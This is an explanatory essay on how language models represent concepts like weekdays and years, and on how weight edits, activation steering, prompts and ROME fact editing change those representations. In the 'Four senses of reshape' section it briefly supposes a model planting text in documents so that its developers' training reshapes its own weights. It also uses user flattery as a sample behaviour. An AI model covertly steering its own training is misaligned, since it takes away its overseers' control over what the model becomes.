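Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the order to how often words appear near each other. Their proofs concern word embeddings of the kind that the word2vec algorithm produces, in which a word has the same vector in every context. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. The normalized co-occurrence of the two words is

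Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often.

Training word2vec is approximately equivalent to choosing word vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The eigenvectors of M give the best choice. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplying by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every word one coordinate. A d-dimensional embedding keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

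Take the seven weekdays, with invented values of M: 1.0 for a day with itself, 0.6 for adjacent days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Sunday and Monday count as adjacent. Monday's row of the matrix is then

1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6,

and each later day's row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. If we renamed Monday as Tuesday, Tuesday as Wednesday and so on, the matrix would stay the same. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry: co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two items.

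The symmetry determines the eigenvectors whatever the four values are. Since the matrix treats all days alike, its eigenvectors can only be patterns that keep their form when moved along by a day. These are the constant pattern and the waves that complete one, two or three full cycles in a week. The cosine wave with one cycle has the values

1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62.

Multiplying these by the matching entries of Monday's row and adding the products gives 1.25, which is 1.25 times the wave's Monday value. Tuesday's row gives 0.78, which is 1.25 times the wave's Tuesday value, and the other rows work the same way. So the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.25. The sine wave with one cycle has the same eigenvalue.

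| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centering | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | none | none |
| 1 | 1.25, twice | 66% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44, twice | 23% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20, twice | 11% | 0.24 |

The constant pattern gives every day the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The leading pair gives day n the coordinates 0.60 cos(2πn/7) and 0.60 sin(2πn/7), which place the seven days evenly around a circle in calendar order, as PCA shows. In the other two pairs of dimensions, the days go around two and three times, so the full arrangement bends through six dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, observed this kind of bending in Mistral 7B, where the weekday and month circles extend into a third component that two-dimensional plots don't show.

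Calendar order requires not only symmetry but also that days co-occur less as the interval between them grows. If we swap the values for adjacent days and for days three apart, the waves with two cycles get the largest eigenvalue after the constant pattern, 1.12. The plot would still show a circle, but with the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

Real text comes close to meeting both conditions. In a copy of English Wikipedia from November 2023, Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on the interval between them and falls off roughly exponentially. A month's co-occurrence with itself doesn't fit this pattern, but the deviation adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves their order unchanged. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve made of waves that need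 not complete whole cycles. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others.

Linear probes can read a date or a location from a curved representation because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line. Adding faster waves improves the approximation. For a concept with one coordinate, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear probe on r components has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as 1/r.

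### Deleting the months' co-occurrence

If the circle depended only on months appearing near other months, it should disappear when that information is erased. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which turns 144 entries of the matrix M into zeros. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, although they edited the matrix rather than the text. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products of the month embeddings closely matched the erased values. The analysis left out "May", which sits off the circle because it is also a verb.

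The circle survives because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word is most frequent around its own time of year. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends on the interval between their times, and the whole seasonal vocabulary shares the same waves. The eigenvalues of these waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects a fixed 144 entries out of 625 million. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

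The weekday example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each day has ten associated words, such as "church" for Sunday, which co-occur with the days and with each other according to the same four values. If every entry between two weekdays is then set to zero, including each day with itself, the leading pair still places the days on a circle, with a radius of 0.55 instead of 0.60. The radius is 0.40 with one associated word per day, and with none, all seven days land on the same point.

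Karkada and colleagues also recovered the circle from a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, even after erasing the months' co-occurrence with one another. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months were not in order. The error fell as they added helper words, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. This is good evidence that the circle comes from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole, at least in word embeddings. Filtering it out of the training text would require removing far more than the sentences that list months.

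### Seven points or a continuous ring

The theory gives positions only for words that exist, and no word names a point between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate points by running Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation of the early phrase shifted toward Sunday and that of the late phrase toward Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represents time continuously.

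*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same movement in Llama 3.1 8B but concluded that it means little. Across 22 clock hours, the time of day shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

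They then looked at ordinary text, using 49,678 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered and seemed to fill much of the space between days. To find the cause, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days also left the gaps unfilled, moving the activation toward the center along the radius of one of the two days.

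The weekday shape is therefore better described as seven points arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. This is consistent with the co-occurrence account, which predicts the positions of the seven words and requires nothing between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as color may behave differently.

### When distance along the curve matches distance in the concept

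Even a well-filled curve could stretch some parts of a concept and compress others. Modell and colleagues worked out when a representation avoids this. In their setup, as in Modell's later work on probes, a concept's vector changes continuously with its value. Here the vectors also have length 1, and the values have a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. The representation then has the same topology as the concept, so the dates of the year form a loop, and a span of years forms an open curve that never crosses itself.

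Matching distances takes a further assumption. For values z and z′ a small distance d apart, the cosine between their vectors must be a smooth function g of d² that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

because g(0) = 1. A small step d in the concept therefore has length √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem: the length of a path along the manifold is the length of the corresponding path in the concept, multiplied by this constant. The theorem doesn't cover straight-line distances, which cut across the curve.

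Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances didn't match because recent years were farther apart. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released. The correlation between distance along the curve and distance on this scale rose to 0.99. The decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long on the logarithmic scale as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They introduced this scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit needs confirmation on models with other release dates.

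In OpenAI's text embeddings, the dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97 without any such adjustment, while the evidence for colors was weaker. Both results required first projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components. The method estimates distance along the curve by adding up steps between near neighbors, so a single step that wrongly cuts across a bend can cause a large error.

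The stretched years don't fit exact translation symmetry. If the similarity of two years depended only on the interval between them, every one-year step would be the same length, whether it began in 1900 or 1998. Karkada and colleagues studied Wikipedia embeddings and Google's Gemma 2 2B, whereas this curve comes from GPT-2, where a sparse autoencoder isolated it. Both results can be right, but the symmetry is at best approximate in GPT-2.

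### How correlated features share space

Co-occurrence also changes how superposition works. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Their inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the word's direction in the compressed space, the reconstruction is

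f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all other words and bᵢ is a learned constant. The sum is the interference from other words. On the usual account of superposition it is noise, which the network keeps small by spreading the directions out and removes with the ReLU.

Interference can also help reconstruction. Suppose two words always appear together, so that f₁ = f₂, and the compressed space has one dimension. If both directions are 1/√2, the reconstruction of the first word is ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁. In one of the trained autoencoders, "December" similarly contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The months formed a circle in a compressed space of 1,000 dimensions, and seasonal words lined up with the months in which they are common.

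This arrangement also works with smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length close to 1 for every word, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Sharing space between correlated words can reduce that total to the number of compressed dimensions, here 1,000. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights during training, therefore favors sharing.

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues showed that the same correlations in the data can produce different shapes, depending on how many dimensions the network has. They generated twelve features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months, and compressed them with a ReLU autoencoder, varying only the number of compressed dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature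 a direction at right angles to all the others.

A circle can also form without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained another to give the compass direction from one US city to another, for 1,000 cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred more often than any other. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The map network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the subspace containing the coordinates, and to 22 percent when they removed that subspace.

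These shapes come from what the network has to compute, since sines, cosines and map coordinates make the answers easy to calculate. A circle in a plot could therefore come from the computation or from how often features occur together in the data. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches the co-occurrence of the features. It does for the months, and GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic also suggests that their circle comes from co-occurrence. In Mistral 7B, which can do some of the arithmetic, both causes may contribute.

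### Shapes that come from prediction

Pairwise co-occurrence does not capture word order or anything beyond a short window. An earlier line of work starts from the information a model needs to predict the next token. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states (three in this case) and emits tokens along the way.

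An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and then sees a token that state A emits with probability 0.8 and states B and C each emit with probability 0.1. The observer's probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the process then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and is otherwise equally likely to move to either of the other two, the probabilities become 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state, and because they add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each sequence of tokens leads to a point, and for the process in this experiment the points form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale.

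Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations at every position and found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The transformer was trained only on tokens, not on the hidden states. A model can therefore acquire a shape that is not a feature of any single input, because the shape reflects what past tokens imply about future ones. This evidence comes from a toy process with known rules. Nobody knows such rules for ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the full predicted shape for a large language model in the same way.

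*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the final layer's output again matched the geometry of belief states, but the activations between attention and the feed-forward part formed a different fractal. Exact belief updating processes tokens one at a time, with each step depending on the last. Attention instead adds up weighted contributions from earlier positions, which produces the intermediate shape. The architecture therefore affects the intermediate geometry, even though the data and the objective account for the final one.

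### From word embeddings to large language models

Karkada and colleagues' proofs hold for word embeddings and rest on assumptions that real text only partly satisfies. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half are negative. A weaker assumption leads to the same waves, but the fitted curves then tend to have the wrong overall scale. Karkada and colleagues also computed their embeddings directly from M, relying on earlier work for the claim that word2vec would learn nearly the same ones.

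Representations in large language models have only been shown to resemble what the theory predicts. The months form a circle and the years a rippled curve in Gemma 2 2B, and the main components for the 48 contiguous US states vary slowly across the map. Earlier studies found that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, so it is plausible that these statistics shape representations in both language models and word embeddings. But Karkada and colleagues altered the statistics only for word embeddings. A comparable test on a language model would require training it on altered text and checking whether the shape changed as predicted.

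The way text is split into tokens also gives Gemma's representations features that the theory doesn't predict. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations although they are a century apart. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

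Context also affects where a word's representation lies. When Gemma's input is only the name of a month, the activation for "May" stays off the circle of months in every layer. When the input is "The month of the year is May", the activation moves toward its place on the circle as it passes through the layers. A theory of word embeddings can't explain this movement, because a word embedding gives "May" a single vector for both the month and the verb. Experimenters have also used prompts to give the weekdays a new order.

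## How editing weights differs from changing activations at inference

A prompt can put the weekdays in a new order, and so could a training run, and the results might look identical on a PCA plot. But the prompt's effect ends with the conversation, while the training run affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. The claim that something "reshaped" a model's geometry is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what changed and who changed it.

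### Four senses of "reshape"

Let F(s; W) be the activation that a model with weights W computes at a chosen layer for the last token of a text s. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Several changes could make it answer "Lyon" instead.

In a change of map, an engineer replaces the weights W with new weights W′, which changes the activation for a text s from F(s; W) to F(s; W′). The engineer could train the model further on sentences that name Lyon as the capital of France, or edit a feed-forward matrix directly. Everyone who asks the edited model for the capital then gets "Lyon", and the activations for unrelated texts may change too.

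A displacement changes an activation during a run, from F(s; W) to F(s; W) + δ, but leaves the weights W unchanged. For example, a researcher could look for a vector δ that makes the later layers produce "Lyon" instead of "Paris" when added to the activation at the word "France". The next run produces "Paris" unless the researcher adds δ again.

Changing the context changes the input text but leaves the weights W the same. If we place the sentence c, "In this novel, the capital of France is Lyon", before the text s, the activation changes from F(s; W) to F(cs; W).

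A self-directed change is defined by its cause, so it has no formula of its own. A model helping to write the novel might put "capital: Lyon" in its working notes to keep the story consistent. This is a change of context that the model makes to pursue a goal. If the model instead wrote "Lyon" into documents because it expected its developers to train it on them, and they did, the result would be a self-directed change of map. A model that happens to write "Lyon" and then repeats it also affects its own later activations, but this doesn't count as self-directed because the model isn't pursuing a goal.

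| | What changes | Inputs affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of map | The weights | Potentially all | Until the weights change again | Restore the old weights | Whoever trains or edits the model |
| Displacement | Activations in one run | Only the runs and positions chosen, and later tokens that attend to them | While the run or its stored keys and values last | Rerun the text without it | Someone with access to the model's internals |
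| Change of context | The preceding text | Tokens after that text | While the text stays in the context | Remove the text and rerun | Whoever writes the text, including the model |
| Self-directed change | Activations or weights | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | The model, in pursuit of a goal |

### Which activations a text can reach

With fixed weights, context can only select among activations that the model could already produce. The argument starts from the fact that the weights determine the map F, so the same text always gives the same activation, apart from rounding. In ordinary use, the model receives nothing but text, so every activation it computes at the chosen layer is F(s; W) for some text s. Together these activations form the reachable set:

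R(W) = {F(s; W) : s fits in the model's context}.

Putting a prompt c before s replaces F(s; W) with F(cs; W). Both belong to R(W), so a prompt can't add a member to R(W) or move an existing one. The same holds for text the model generates, documents it retrieves and notes it saved earlier, because they all enter the model as text.

For example, suppose a model reads two tokens, t₁ and t₂, each worth 0 or 1, and computes t₁ + 3t₂. The four possible texts produce activations of 0, 1, 3 and 4. Changing the first token can move the activation from 3 to 4. No text produces 3.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of 3 at inference does. Changing the weight from 3 to 2 changes the activations that texts can produce to 0, 1, 2 and 3.

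A displacement can also land inside the reachable set, as adding 1 to 3 does in this example. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this almost never happens in transformers. The set of possible texts is at most countable, so adding a random vector to one text's activation has probability zero of producing exactly another text's activation, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a ratio of two whole numbers.

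A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it isn't random but depends on the same weights as the activations it displaces. Mishra and colleagues therefore write the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the weights. If the network uses smooth nonlinear functions, this function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. So if the distance is nonzero for even one choice of weights, randomly chosen weights avoid an exact match with probability 1. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends this from random initial weights to trained ones.

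A researcher can force a match at one position by setting δ to the exact difference between two activations. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from the sentence about the Louvre into the one about the Colosseum. But Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token. The copied vector is natural on its own but not in combination with the rest of the run.

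These theorems are weaker than they sound because they concern exact equality. Even a displacement too small to affect any output would leave the reachable set. The proofs also assume infinitely precise numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the 768-number activations of the smallest GPT-2 can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, values. About 10⁴⁸¹⁴ texts fit in its context, so many would have to share an activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such rounding and leave near matches to future work. They did search token by token in three small models for matching prompts of the same length, and the steered activations were far from those of every candidate.

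Moving an activation at inference can still imitate a prompt's effect on later computation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method that steers a single token so that, for one particular query, an attention head returns what it would have returned from a whole prompt. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the original query, measured in the subspace that affects the result, and never exceeds a cap. Steering can also stay closer to natural activations by following a curved path through them instead of a straight line, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

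### The activations a model actually visits

One could object that the reachable set is the wrong set to study, because nobody will ever run most of the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ texts, and researchers plot shapes from the few activations that a model produces. The representation manifold depends on which inputs count as ordinary, so a company changes it by putting the same instructions before every conversation. In the two-token example, texts that begin with 0 produce the values 0 and 3, while texts that begin with 1 produce 1 and 4.

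The objection is right about what a plot shows. A prompt can change the shape of the visited set, and perhaps its dimension, without changing the weights. The reachable-set argument doesn't limit how different the new shape can look, because so many activations are reachable. It does show that every point in the new shape was reachable before, and that removing the prompt restores the old shape exactly. A claim that a prompt reorganized a model's representations should therefore be read as a claim about the visited set.

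Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, draw a similar distinction for training. They approximate the probability of a behavior, such as flattering the user, by

p = σ(βᵀ(z + τ)), with z = Uᵀφ,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here φ is a standardized vector of internal measurements, U is a small set of directions in which the behavior shows up, and z is the position of the current state along those directions. The vector β specifies how the position affects the behavior, and τ sets the threshold. Wang and colleagues call it rewriting when training moves U. They call it reweighting when U stays in place and training changes either the positions the model visits or the values of β and τ. So even a change of map can leave a particular shape largely intact and mainly affect which parts of it the model visits.

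### When steering equals a weight edit

The boundary between displacement and change of map is less sharp than the table suggests. The feed-forward part of a layer ends by computing Mz + b, where z is its wide internal vector, M is a matrix and b is a learned constant called the bias. Adding a steering vector δ to the result at every position gives

(Mz + b) + δ = Mz + (b + δ),

which is what the model would compute if its bias were b + δ. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a special case of a parameter update. Some models, including Llama, have no bias at this point, so an engineer would have to add one. Editing M alone can't replace it, because every matrix sends the zero vector to zero.

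This fits the reachable-set argument. The steered activations almost surely lie outside R(W), the set of activations that prompts to the original model can produce, but ordinary prompts to the edited model produce all of them. At the steered layer, the cloud of activations shifts by δ and keeps its shape, although later layers may distort it.

Steering can also remove a direction. If v has length 1, the component of h along v is v(vᵀh), and subtracting it gives

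h − v(vᵀh) = (I − vvᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix. With v = (1, 0), this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). If a layer writes h = Mz, removing v from its output is the same as replacing M with (I − vvᵀ)M, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows. *MidSteer* (2026) points out that after this replacement the model runs at its original speed. Unlike a shift, removal can change the shape of the cloud. It would flatten the weekday ring onto a line segment if v lay in the plane of the ring.

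Every layer adds to the residual stream, so keeping the direction v out of it everywhere requires multiplying every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, by I − vvᵀ. Removing v at only one layer is harder to reproduce by editing weights. Earlier layers may use v and later ones may write it back, so an exact equivalent would generally require an extra matrix that the architecture lacks.

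Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, generalizes both kinds of steering. It freezes the model and trains a small function that alters activations at chosen layers and positions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the formula for its main variant, LoReFT, which for a single direction u of length 1 is

Φ(h) = h + u(wᵀh + b − uᵀh).

The component of the activation h along u is uᵀh, and the function replaces it with wᵀh + b. Training sets the vector w and the number b. With h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and b = 1, the new component is 5 and the activation becomes (5, 4). Setting w and b to zero removes the component along u. Setting w equal to u adds the constant vector bu to every activation.

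This function is affine, meaning that it multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant. If it acts at every position next to a linear layer, an engineer can merge it into that layer's weights and bias. The normalization steps between layers complicate this, because they divide an activation by its overall size, which depends on all its coordinates. According to *WAQS* (2026), one can still merge an affine intervention applied after such a step into the next linear layer. Merging it into the normalization works only if the matrix is diagonal, because normalization has one adjustable scale per coordinate.

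Some training methods are hard to classify as either editing weights or changing activations. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), one experimental condition freezes the model and uses rewards for correct answers to train only steering vectors, which the title also describes as biases. LoRA, a common and efficient fine-tuning method, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. In its smallest form, it adds gkᵀ, where g and k are vectors. The output for an input z then changes by g(kᵀz), which *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

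### Steering at chosen tokens

A fixed weight edit can't reproduce every rule about which tokens to steer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* considers steering only the prompt's tokens, not the ones the model generates. Suppose that one user types "The capital of France is" and the model adds "Paris", while another user types all six words. The texts are identical, but prompt-only steering shifts the activation at "Paris" only for the second user. Any fixed set of weights computes the same activation in both cases, so no weight edit is equivalent to this intervention. Chat software usually inserts markers between turns, which would make the two texts different, and weights could in principle respond to that difference.

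Steering only at "France" is easier to imitate with a weight edit. A LoRA update gkᵀ would imitate it if kᵀz were 1 for every activation z at "France" and 0 for all others. Real activations are unlikely to separate so cleanly, so the update would probably affect some other tokens too.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares steering and fine-tuning more generally. When a matrix W multiplies an activation h, adding Δh to the activation changes the result by WΔh, and adding ΔW to the weights changes it by (ΔW)h. These two changes are equal for every h if, for example, Δh = Dh for some matrix D and ΔW = WD. But shifting the input to a feed-forward block doesn't account for changes to the block's last matrix, so shifting activations after the block can reproduce the effects of some weight changes that shifting them before the block can't.

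They also show that each method can do things the other can't. For example, a block that computes x + ReLU(x) for a single number x sends 1 to 2 and −1 to −1, and we want it to send −1 to −3 while still sending 1 to 2.

- Fine-tuning the weight on the ReLU gives x + αReLU(x), which always sends −1 to −1.
- Steering the block's output by a fixed factor gives β(x + ReLU(x)), where the output for 1 is always −2 times the output for −1.
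- Doing both works: with α = −1/3 and β = 3, the outputs are 2 and −3.

The example considers only linear steering and changes to the block's final weight. In a full model, fine-tuning can also change the weights inside the block and in other layers. On the tasks Adila and colleagues tested, steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning in average accuracy while training 0.04 percent as many parameters, but two methods with similar accuracy may still treat individual inputs differently.

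### Context as an implicit weight update

A change of context can also be rewritten as a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first matrix is W. For a given token, let a be the output of attention without some piece of context, and let a + d be the output with it. If a isn't zero, then

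W(a + d) = (W + (Wd)aᵀ/|a|²)a,

because aᵀa/|a|² = 1. The left side is what the model computes with the context. The right side is what it would compute without the context but with a different matrix.

For example, if W = [2, 0; 0, 1], a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), then the left side is W(1, 1) = (2, 1). On the right side, Wd = (0, 1) and |a|² = 1, so the added matrix is [0, 0; 1, 0] and the new matrix is [2, 0; 1, 1]. Multiplying this by a also gives (2, 1).

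The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest matrix that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries d past the feed-forward part, so an exact equivalent requires changing the bias too. With both changes made in every layer of a ten-layer transformer, the rewritten computation matched the original to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for newer designs such as Google's Gemma.

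In our example, a could be the attention output at "is" without the sentence about the novel, and a + d the output with it. The formula then gives weights with which the model would answer "Lyon" to the question alone. Unlike in an ordinary edit, the software never computes these weights, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. Finding d requires running the model with the context, and the update disappears when the context is removed.

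The update also differs for each token, whereas an ordinary edit uses one matrix for all tokens. If another token has a = (0, 1) and the context again adds d = (0, 1), the correct output is W(0, 2) = (0, 2). The matrix [2, 0; 1, 1] from the first token instead gives (0, 1), the same output as without the context.

The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't by itself show that the model has learned anything. It would also convert d into a weight update if d were a steering vector added by a researcher instead of a displacement caused by a prompt. This works because, for any single nonzero input, there is always a change to the matrix that gives the same output as a given change to the input.

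Context comes closer to a fixed edit in linear attention, a simplified design that uses the dot products of queries and keys directly instead of turning them into proportions. For a query q, the context contributes

Σ(kᵢ · q)vᵢ = (Σvᵢkᵢᵀ)q,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of its tokens. The matrix in parentheses is the same for every query. It still comes from the text and disappears with it, and standard attention has no such matrix because its proportions depend on all the keys together.

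*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the update permanent. The method collects the values of a and d for many tokens, with and without an instruction, then adds the average d to a bias and fits a single change to the matrix by least squares. Saving these edits changes the map, so the model can follow the instruction without receiving it. In Gemma 3 1B, the instruction and the edited weights both produced correct answers every time when the task was adding or multiplying short lists of numbers. When naming a country's capital, the model was correct 79.0 percent of the time with the instruction and 47.6 percent with the edited weights alone. So one fixed edit can replace some prompts but loses much of the benefit of others.

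### Is in-context learning a form of training?

Some researchers go further and claim that a model learning from examples in its prompt is in effect training itself by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. Dherin and colleagues show that their implicit updates, taken one context token at a time, have the form of gradient descent steps. But they concede that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error.

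Their better evidence comes from transformers trained on linear regression problems, where the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same directions as gradient descent on the same examples and reduced the error similarly. It is unclear whether this carries over to language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and layers but leaves models trained on language to future work.

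Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, had already objected to relying on such models. Earlier studies of this claim trained transformers specifically on sequences of worked examples, or chose their weights by hand. One handmade construction requires more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but far fewer are zero in Meta's LLaMA. These studies show that a transformer can carry out gradient descent, but they don't show that ordinary language models do so.

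Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but changing the order of examples in a prompt changed the model's predictions. Order also affected these predictions more than it affected those from variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. On news classification, switching from prompting to fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's ten most likely tokens more than reordering the examples in the prompt did. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes through at most eight examples, whereas some of the theories equate a layer with a single step of gradient descent, so this comparison doesn't rule out every version of the claim that the two are equivalent. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

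This is consistent with the formula of Dherin and colleagues, whose update depends on the order of the context and needn't resemble training. But it undercuts the inference that, because in-context learning is equivalent to some weight update, it works like fine-tuning. Whether in-context learning counts as learning is a separate question. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that it does in a mathematical sense, even though the model doesn't explicitly encode the examples it is given.

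## What weight changes do to the geometry

Editing a model's weights so that it names Lyon as the capital of France may also bend or break unrelated shapes in its representations, such as the ring formed by the days of the week. These side effects are easiest to see with methods that change one fact at a time, because the intended change is so small.

### Editing a fact with one matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In another noisy run, they replaced one activation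 with its value from the clean run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" this restored.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

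They then treated the last matrix of such a block, W, as a store of keys and values. The block's wide internal vector is the key k, and its output Wk is the value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) Editing a fact requires a key for the subject and a value that leads to the new answer. ROME computes the key k\* by averaging the internal vector at the subject over many short random contexts. It finds the value v\* by searching numerically for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when substituted for the block's output at the subject. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still identifies the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

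ROME then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that send k\* to v\*, this one disturbs the outputs for the collected keys least, measured by squared error.

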